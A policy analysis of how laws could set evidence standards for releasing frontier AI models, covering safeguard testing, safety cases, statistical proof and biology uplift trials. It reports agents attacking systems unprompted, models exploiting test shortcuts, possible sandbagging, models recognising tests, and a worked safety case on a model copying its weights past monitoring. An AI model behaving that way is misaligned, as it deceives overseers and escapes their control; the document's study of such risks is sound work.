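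- A threat simulation gives novices a safe imitation of the main steps of an attack. Some use the model and others do not, and evaluators compare how many succeed.

Trials with human participants cost far more than automated tests, so a developer allowed to choose its own evidence will be tempted to rely on automated tests.

A low score may not mean that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators may have put too little effort into elicitation, or the model may have refused questions that it could answer. It may also have underperformed deliberately (sandbagging). Comparisons between models can also mislead. If the older model saw the test questions during training, its score is too high, and the new model looks less capable than it is. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a new skill, such as operating a computer, can create new risks even in a model with unremarkable benchmark scores.

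#### Safeguards keep the capability from misusers

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can argue that attackers will not be able to use that ability. The best evidence is that skilled testers tried hard to get past the safeguards and failed. Testers might use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. If users will be able to retrain the model, testers might also retrain it to remove its refusals.

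The claim that a developer's safeguards prevent misuse of a model fails if even one jailbreak works reliably. It also fails if someone steals the weights, because they can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. The claim is very hard to sustain for an open-weight model, because anyone can get the weights.

A test before release lasts weeks, but the public can attack a released model for years. The evaluator should therefore report how much work each successful attack took, and whether the developer noticed it and could block it.

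#### The model does not tend to pursue harmful aims

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did so without being told to attack. Tests of ability and of safeguards against misuse do not show whether a model will behave this way. Evaluators must observe the model during long, realistic tasks in which deceiving its user or exceeding its permissions would help it succeed. Logs of the developer's own use of the model are also valuable because they record real work.

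The main difficulty is that a model behaving well only because it recognises a test can produce the same results as one that always behaves well. As Bengio and colleagues warned, models increasingly recognise tests. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions. A claim that the model is safe also fails if users give it tools or goals unlike those in the test.

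#### The remaining risk is below a stated level

This claim combines the others into an estimate of how likely a given harm is with all safeguards in place. The evidence is a model of each route to the harm, with a probability for every step, similar to the earlier calculation for the example duty.

A safety claim fails if there is a route to harm that nobody thought of, or if evaluators wrongly assume that safeguards fail independently. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the same disguise gets requests past both filters, the figure could be as high as 10%.

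#### The release adds little to existing risk

A developer may accept that its model could help an attacker but argue that other models or ordinary websites already offer the same help. California's definition of catastrophic risk allows for this argument. Evidence for it needs to compare what an attacker could achieve with and without the new model, given everything else available. Showing that the same facts are in a library is not enough, because a model that corrects an attacker's mistakes can be far more useful than textbooks.

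Small increases can also add up. If each release is allowed to be 5% riskier than the one before, the risk roughly doubles after 14 releases. At the 24 major releases a year assumed for the eight developers, this could take seven months if each developer compared its model with the latest one from any company. A fixed reference point, such as what people could do on a given date, prevents this drift.

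A law does not have to require all five claims. For misuse, a developer could show either that the model lacks the ability to do harm or that safeguards protect it from misuse. For accidents with autonomous agents, the developer would need to show that the model is incapable of serious harm, that it behaves well, or that outside controls would stop it.

### How to write the requirement

A usable requirement settles six matters.

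1. **The harm.** The state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is one option.
2. **The actor.** Evaluators need to know whose attack they are imitating, including that person's skills, money and time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers severe risks, does this well for theft of weights. Its minimum standard assumes attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and good equipment but no access inside the company.
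3. **The model version.** A developer may have a version for the public, a version without safeguards and several specialised ones. A test of the public version shows little about what a thief could do with the weights.
4. **The conditions of use.** These include the tools the model can operate, how much computation it can spend on a question and whether users can retrain it.
5. **The safety margin.** This is the gap between the test result and the limit, which allows for errors in the test and for later improvements.
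6. **The event that triggers a new test.** Examples are a new tool, further training or a serious incident.

A bad clause on biological weapons might read:

> A developer shall conduct appropriate testing for biological risks before releasing a frontier model.

A multiple-choice biology quiz could satisfy this clause, and the developer could release the model whatever the result. A better one might read:

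> Before releasing a covered model, a developer must show that the model would not substantially help a person with a biology degree, $100,000 and one year to carry out a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An evaluator must compare people who use the model with people who use only the internet, on a safe simulation of the main steps. Help is substantial if the model raises the share who succeed by more than five percentage points. The evaluator must test the most capable version, without safeguards and with every tool that users will have, and add the improvement expected from a year of better tools and prompts. If the result exceeds the limit, the developer may release the model only with safeguards that keep the help available to such a person within the limit. The evaluator must first try to defeat those safeguards. The developer must repeat the evaluation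 before it retrains the model, adds a tool or publishes the weights, after any incident that casts doubt on the result, and at least once a year.

The figures in this clause are illustrative, and a legislature would have to defend its own. The clause covers only one type of actor, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in the hands of trained scientists, who would need a separate clause. It also does not specify how many participants the comparison needs, which depends on the standard of proof. Still, a developer could tell from the clause what to prepare, and an outsider could tell whether the evaluator had done what it requires.

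### Three ways to frame the duty

A prescriptive duty specifies the test and the passing score. An outcome-based duty sets a result, such as a limit on risk, and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. Under a management-based duty, the developer chooses a method, justifies it and follows it.

| Duty | Precision | How a developer could game it | How quickly it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
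| Prescriptive | High | Train the model on similar questions, or tune it to score just below the limit | Within a few years, sometimes months |
| Outcome-based | High on paper, but low if nobody can measure the outcome | Choose favourable assumptions | Slowly |
| Management-based | Low | Choose an easy method and document it well | Slowly, if the developer has to keep the method current |

Tests named in a statute quickly become outdated. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects that was once the most widely used benchmark for frontier models. No model trained before 2020 did significantly better than guessing, but by 2024 the best models scored about as well as human experts. A statute that named MMLU in 2020 would have needed a different test by 2024.

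Fixed rules also give a company little reason to look for dangers the rules do not mention. Buhl and colleagues describe how the energy, petrochemical and transport industries once assured safety by following design rules. Critics made this objection after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, and several industries moved towards requiring companies to argue that their systems were safe.

An outcome-based duty works well when the regulator can measure the outcome, as with smoke from a chimney. For severe AI risks, the regulator must act before a catastrophe happens, so in practice the duty requires the developer to predict the outcome convincingly. It then has much the same weakness as a management-based duty, because the developer knows more than the regulator about whether the prediction is sound.

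The state laws are mainly management-based, and a company can comply with them while following a weak method. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would add minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Developers would have to explain in their frameworks why their tests are sufficient. They would also have to define their thresholds by model behaviour or test results, which an examiner can check more easily than a promise to keep risk "low". The regulator would update the standards regularly but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. This would stop developers from weakening their commitments, but it would also make an excessive requirement hard to correct.

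*Certified Safe* proposes a process based on how the US government certifies new types of aircraft. While a model is in training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to demonstrate each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. The paper accepts that writing a specific and complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them are both unsolved problems.

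The statute can sensibly specify the harm, the actor and the limit, because these are political choices and change slowly. The regulator can recommend tests in guidance that it revises at least once a year. A developer with a better method could use it after showing that it supports the same claim at least as well. The better clause above is less flexible because it fixes the kind of test as well as the outcome, but it does not name a particular benchmark.

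### What the EU's code requires

The EU's code is mostly management-based, but with detailed rules about what the developer must justify.

Signatories must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. They must then explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, a signatory must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and may have to withdraw a model that is already on sale.

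Under the code, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out (2025) that the company must do so in advance, which should stop it from relaxing its limits just before a release. However, a signatory does not have to confirm its framework until two weeks before it puts the model on the market, when it may already know most of the test results. It can also update the framework later if it records how and why.

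The code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the test, the test may have missed something, and users may get around the safeguards. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for one year of expected improvements from better prompts and supporting software, plus the effect of further training with a tenth of the original computation. Once the model's improvements have used up that allowance, the developer must make its argument again.

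An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning its result is accurate for the situation tested, and external validity, meaning the result is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce it. Evaluators must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, using tools similar to those the model will have in practice. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, enough computation to repeat tests, and enough time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.

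That is about four weeks, nearly twice the half-month delay assumed for the example duty. If evaluators could start only when a model was otherwise ready for release, the assumed cost of delay would rise from $2 billion a year to about $3.7 billion. Starting on a near-final version would avoid most of this.

A signatory's report to the EU's AI Office must include all relevant results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples help an official understand a test but will rarely reveal an uncommon problem. If 1% of outputs show the model cheating, there is a 95% chance that none of the five will.

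Under the code, a signatory must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its argument for releasing a model, then update its report if one of them occurs. Serious incidents, near misses, new tools and better test methods can also require an update. For its most capable models, a signatory must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The requirement to update is one of the code's best features, because an evaluation can become out of date.

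A signatory can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A newer reference model must have passed the full assessment itself, which limits the upward drift described earlier. But a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify as a reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have had a comparable assessment, though this problem will shrink as those models become obsolete.

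### Safety cases

A safety case uses evidence to argue that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting, whereas a safety framework sets a company's policy for all its models. A developer can show that a model stays below every threshold in its framework, but a safety case must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

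Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants its researchers to use a new model internally before release.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | One version of the model, on the company's own servers, without internet access, for six months |
| Objective | The chance that the model copies its weights to an outside computer is below 1 in 10,000 |
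| Arguments | The model cannot get past the network's controls. If it tried, monitoring would stop it in time. |
| Evidence | The model failed in all 200 tests in which evaluators told it to escape. Monitoring stopped 97 of 100 staged attempts. |

A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the objective. After 200 failures, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the model's success rate is below about 1.5%. Monitoring misses 3% of attempts. If the two protections fail independently, an attempt could have up to a 0.045% chance of success, or about 1 in 2,200, which is more than four times the limit.

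The objective therefore holds only if the chance that the model makes an attempt is below about one in five, assuming it makes at most one. The developer has not argued this and would need evidence about the model's behaviour to do so. It could also close the gap by running more tests or improving its monitoring. The safety case shows the gap and these ways to close it, whereas a list of test results might not have revealed it.

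The scope of the safety case is just as important. If a researcher connects the model to the internet in the second month, the case no longer applies, even though the model has not changed.

Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. They also say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of models with much more dangerous capabilities. A legislature that requires safety cases should therefore expect that developers will be unable to write a convincing one for some models. It should decide beforehand what happens then, because a law that lets developers release those models anyway only requires them to write a document.

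### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most developers' frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which require the developer to add safeguards once a model reaches a specified capability. A typical threshold is the ability to give a person with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. Evaluators can test a model against a capability threshold fairly directly, but assessing it against a risk threshold also requires assumptions about attackers and defences. CSET reported in 2025 that developers had left their thresholds for acceptable risk "almost universally undefined".

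A legislature can use a risk threshold to decide where a capability threshold should be. For one kind of attack, and while the probabilities are small,

added yearly risk = N × q × (m − 1)

where N is the number of serious attempts a year, q is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and m is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each has a one in a million chance of success. A model that doubles the chance adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If that is the most the legislature will accept, the capability threshold belongs at the point where a model doubles an attacker's chance of success. With 1,000 attempts a year, the model could raise it by only 10%. These inputs are invented.

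Nobody knows the true values of N and q. Attacks of this kind are so rare that estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a developer that has to stay below a numerical limit can choose whichever estimate suits it. Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety case sets the limit at a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test could confirm that a model meets such a limit, so the case would rest almost entirely on its assumptions.

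The EU's code partly accommodates the objection by requiring signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk but letting them use words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", instead of numbers. The uncertainty remains, though. One company may use "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10 and another to mean 1 in 1,000, and a regulator reading both reports cannot tell. Choosing a capability threshold also involves a judgement about risk, since a developer with no view of the risk would have no reason to choose one level over another.

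The objection is therefore a good reason not to make a numerical risk limit the legal test for release at present, but a weak one for excusing developers from giving numbers at all. A law could make capability thresholds binding and require each developer to publish the range of risk it believes those thresholds imply, along with its assumptions. If two developers' ranges differed a hundredfold, the regulator could see which assumption caused the difference and look for evidence about it.

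### Did US officials hold back models on unspecified criteria?

ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but does not name the releases. If this description is right, the United States already has an approval requirement, and nobody outside the government knows what a developer must demonstrate to meet it.

Two episodes in June 2026 come closest. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department lifted on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, so the government interrupted a release that had already happened. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with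 officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

The White House denies that it approves releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, quotes an official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But unnamed sources told CNBC that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. On paper, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports the official's account, because it expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026). However, OpenAI received its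 request about two weeks after the government restricted a rival's models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

The government finished a testing framework in August. Participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that month with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

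The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than ARI's. In June 2026, officials restricted or slowed access to models from two companies, using criteria they had not published. Two episodes are too few to show that this happens "regularly". Since August the government has had criteria, at least for hacking ability, so "undisclosed" is now more accurate than "unspecified".

The difference matters little to developers, who still cannot tell which claim they have to support. They might have to show that their model cannot find serious software flaws, that their safeguards would stop an attacker, or that the model adds little to what existing ones can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order has no public definition of the models it covers and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Stern's study of medical devices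 suggests that this kind of uncertainty can cause long delays.

Some companies also know more about the framework than others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published.

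Some secrecy about safety tests is justified. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models on the answers and attackers could learn from the tasks. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the claim that a developer must support, the kind of attacker assumed and the consequences of failing.

ARI would also let named senior officials halt a dangerous model in an emergency, under criteria set by statute. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Imminent harm would be hard to prove, as it would be under the similar power in Anthropic's draft bill. ARI relies mainly on ordinary standards, which require each developer's framework to state in advance the conditions for stopping development or release.

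## Setting how strong the evidence must be

The sample clause on biological weapons limits how much a model may help an attacker, but it does not specify how sure anyone must be that the model stays within the limit. A developer could cite a trial with ten participants or one with a thousand. The law therefore also needs a burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive, and a standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence must be.

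### Who has to show what

The burden of proof matters most when tests give no clear answer. Under a licence like the one in the MONITOR Act, an inconclusive result could keep a model off the market, because the developer needs approval. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the model would go on sale despite the same result, because the government would have to prove the danger. The example duty requires the developer to obtain an evaluation but not to convince anyone with it.

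The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they hold most of the evidence. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that data from real use is often the most informative, but that outside evaluators generally cannot see it because users' conversations are private. If the burden fell on a regulator, it would have to use data that the company controls to show that a model is dangerous. Placing the burden on the developer gives it a reason to collect that data and analyse it well.

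Critics can reply that nobody can prove a negative. A regulator afraid of blame could always ask for one more test, and a useful model might never reach the public. This problem is serious if the law sets no standard, but much less so if the law specifies a result the developer has to reach. Once the developer reaches it, the law could also shift the burden, so that an official who still wanted to block the model would need evidence against it.

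Companies face the same choice in their own safety frameworks. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic can now continue when the evidence is inconclusive, which used to be a reason for it to slow down or stop.

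### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and evaluators run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still credible at 95% confidence, they look for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

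p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it, using the average price of $1.84 per run from the agent leaderboard.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Cost at $1.84 a run | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $552 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $5,520 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | $5.5 million | 1,000 |

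Testing for rare failures quickly becomes unaffordable when each trial is a long task. At $100 per trial, 3 million trials would cost $300 million, more than the example duty's assumed yearly cost for all eight developers.

The rule also holds only if evaluators report every trial. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in a 300-trial test, so a developer that repeats the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result to show a regulator. A law should therefore require developers to disclose all their runs. Even one failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 1% to 1.6% for 300 trials.

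Evaluators can sometimes estimate failure rates that are too low to test directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, instead of only recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, which allows forecasts at up to a thousand times the tested volume. A developer could use a million test queries to forecast harmful answers across a billion, provided the later queries resemble the tested ones.

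### When real users differ from the test

The rule of three fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose evaluators test ten wordings of each of 30 scenarios and see no failures. If the model treats all ten wordings of a scenario alike, the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 30 would, and the upper limit is 10%, not 1%.

It also fails if the test leaves out the people most likely to cause harm. Suppose a model never gives harmful help to ordinary users but gives it in 20% of attempts by skilled attackers, who send one request in 10,000. A test with 3 million requests from ordinary users would find no failures and seem to show a rate below one in a million. The true rate is one in 50,000, so attackers would get 20,000 harmful answers in a billion requests. Attackers also share the methods that work, so their success rate could rise after release.

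Many safety tests have the opposite bias. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that developers often choose prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. The failure rate on these prompts is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a failure. OpenAI therefore takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Its researchers count the failures to forecast how common they will be after release, then check the forecast against real traffic. In a study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted whether a type of failure would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast based on challenging prompts. Both figures cover only types of failure whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

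Agents are harder to test by replaying past conversations, because their behaviour depends on files and computer systems that the replay has to imitate. Replays also cannot show how people will use an ability that the earlier model lacked. A regulator therefore needs deliberate attacks to test the safeguards, as well as replayed conversations to estimate everyday failures.

### Weighing the two possible errors

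A regulator can make two mistakes: allowing a dangerous model or holding back a safe one. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. These figures are invented. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

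Of the 830 models that the test clears, 20 are dangerous, so a cleared model has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. More than half of the flagged models are safe.

Whether 2.4% is low enough depends on the cost of each mistake. If withholding a model costs W and releasing a dangerous one costs D, release makes sense when the probability of danger is below

W/D

If, for illustration, withholding a model costs $2 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $100 billion, release is justified only when the probability that the model is dangerous is no more than 2%. Releasing a model cleared by one test still carries an expected loss of $2.4 billion, which is more than the cost of withholding it, so one test is not enough.

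If a second test has the same accuracy and makes its errors independently, 4 of the 100 dangerous models and 729 of the 900 safe ones pass both tests. A model that passes both has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. The table compares the average cost per model of four policies.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Models withheld | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | $10 billion |
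| Withhold everything | 0 | 1,000 | $2 billion |
| Release after passing one test | 20 | 170 | $2.3 billion |
| Release after passing two independent tests | 4 | 267 | $0.9 billion |

The 0.5% figure assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Two tests that use similar prompts may miss the same dangerous models, and so may two tests that a model recognises as tests. If the second test repeats the first one's results, the probability stays at 2.4%. A partly independent second test can still help. If its errors on safe models are independent, it brings the probability below 2% as long as it catches just over a quarter of the dangerous models that the first one missed. Evaluators should therefore choose a second test that works differently from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

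The required strength of evidence also depends on the assumptions about danger and cost. If fewer than about 8% of new models were dangerous, one test would be enough. A $2 billion loss equals eight months of waiting at the $250 million a month assumed earlier for a model's improvement. If the developer could find and fix a fault in one month, withholding the model would cost only $250 million, and the limit would fall to 0.25%, which even two independent tests would not meet. A short delay is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence of danger than a long one.

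A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it at the first signs of trouble. If withdrawal kept the loss to $10 billion, the limit would be 20% and one test would be more than enough. Developers cannot withdraw open-weight models once they are released, so the law should require stronger evidence before release.

American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If a regulator had to meet that standard to block a model, it would have to allow one with a 40% chance of being dangerous. On the figures above, it would accept an expected loss of $40 billion to avoid a loss of $2 billion. The civil standard makes sense when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, which is rarely true of a severe risk.

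### Why drug approval is an imperfect model

The FDA has traditionally expected two well-controlled trials showing that a new drug works, along with evidence that it is safe. At the usual level of statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance in both of two independent trials. The FDA can accept one trial with supporting evidence, and it tolerates worse side effects in a drug for a fatal illness, so its standard also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

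AI regulators should be careful about copying this system. A drug company has to find an effect, so a trial that is too small or badly run hurts its case. The developer of a language model hopes to find no dangerous effect, so such a trial works in its favour. The developer could present a result of "no significant difference" as proof of safety, although the same result can keep a drug off the market.

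The FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs is a better model. The agency worried that some of these drugs caused heart attacks. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the drug's relative risk was below 1.8, which ruled out an 80% increase in risk. If the upper end was still above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval. A small trial would have failed this requirement because it produces a wide interval, so companies had a reason to run large ones.

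Even large drug trials miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the rule of three shows only that the reaction affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. AI developers need such monitoring even more, because a pill stays the same after its trial, whereas a developer can change what a model is able to do by connecting it to a new tool.

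### What a trial with 153 novices ruled out

The largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology shows how much a conclusion can depend on reading the whole interval. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt, over eight weeks, five tasks that imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

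Four of the people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the models were no help.

The confidence interval supports a weaker conclusion. Participants with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but it does not rule out a doubling, the capability threshold in the earlier illustration.

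The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest the models helped a little. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

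#### A trial large enough for the sample clause

Hong and colleagues' trial would not have settled whether the models met the sample clause's limit of five percentage points. A standard calculation from their counts gives an interval from about −10 to +7 points for the rise in the share of people who succeed. The clause needs two more sentences:

> The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this rise must be below five percentage points. An inconclusive result does not meet this requirement.

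If 6% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard. On the same schedule of 39 four-hour sessions, 700 participants would work about 109,000 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would be $2.7 million, more than the $2 million per trial assumed in the high-case cost estimate. A trial that measured progress through intermediate steps would need fewer people, but the legislature would then have to decide how much progress is dangerous.

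The trial also took eight weeks, whereas the example duty is assumed to delay a release by half a month. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial ended. Such trials are therefore better suited to a yearly check, with a safety margin for newer models, than to a test of every release.

Computer-based tests are faster but can produce very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two findings are compatible, because answering questions about biology does not require steady hands or the ability to recognize healthy cells. The computer-based result may be more relevant to an attacker who already has those skills.

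### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. An attacker with more practice might get more help from the same models.

Automated tests have the same weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the limit on how much text models could process during simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound. But a developer needs an upper bound to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

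Upper limits on models' abilities are getting harder to establish. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, so the test scores alone would not have supported it.

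A low success rate can also be falsely reassuring if an attacker can afford many attempts. If a model breaks into a system in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs about $2,500 on average. OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider reporting this expected cost along with the success rate.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tests, and removing those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. A regulator that relied on the first figure might have held back the model unnecessarily.

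Models that recognise a test create a different problem. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. The model answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition. The result is still somewhat reassuring, but it is better evidence of how the model behaves when it suspects a test than of how it behaves at other times. In a March review, METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic concerned the same weakness in tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

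Running more trials of the same kind does not help, because a model that recognises one as a test is likely to recognise the others. Evaluators can set aside trials with visible signs of recognition. If half of 300 clean trials show such signs, the remaining 150 support an upper limit of 2% instead of 1%, and even that limit assumes the model never recognises a test without mentioning it in its output. Replayed conversations are more promising, since models seem to suspect a test in them about as rarely as in real use.

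### Accepting a conclusion but not its evidence

An evaluator can agree that a model is safe enough and still find the developer's evidence inadequate. METR has done this repeatedly in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a chain of eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims. One claim is that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four kinds of evidence, each of which it considers to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely": its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Four moderately reassuring findings can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. They add much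 less if the same weakness affects several of them, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

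These judgements are consistent. A building inspector can think a house is unlikely to burn down tonight and still fail its smoke alarm. But models improve, so a regulator that approved a model because its capabilities were limited should not extend the approval to its successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, so someone who saw only the published report would probably have been too confident.

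METR had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The report relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Evidence that emerges after release can justify keeping a model on sale, but it is not available when the developer decides whether to release it.

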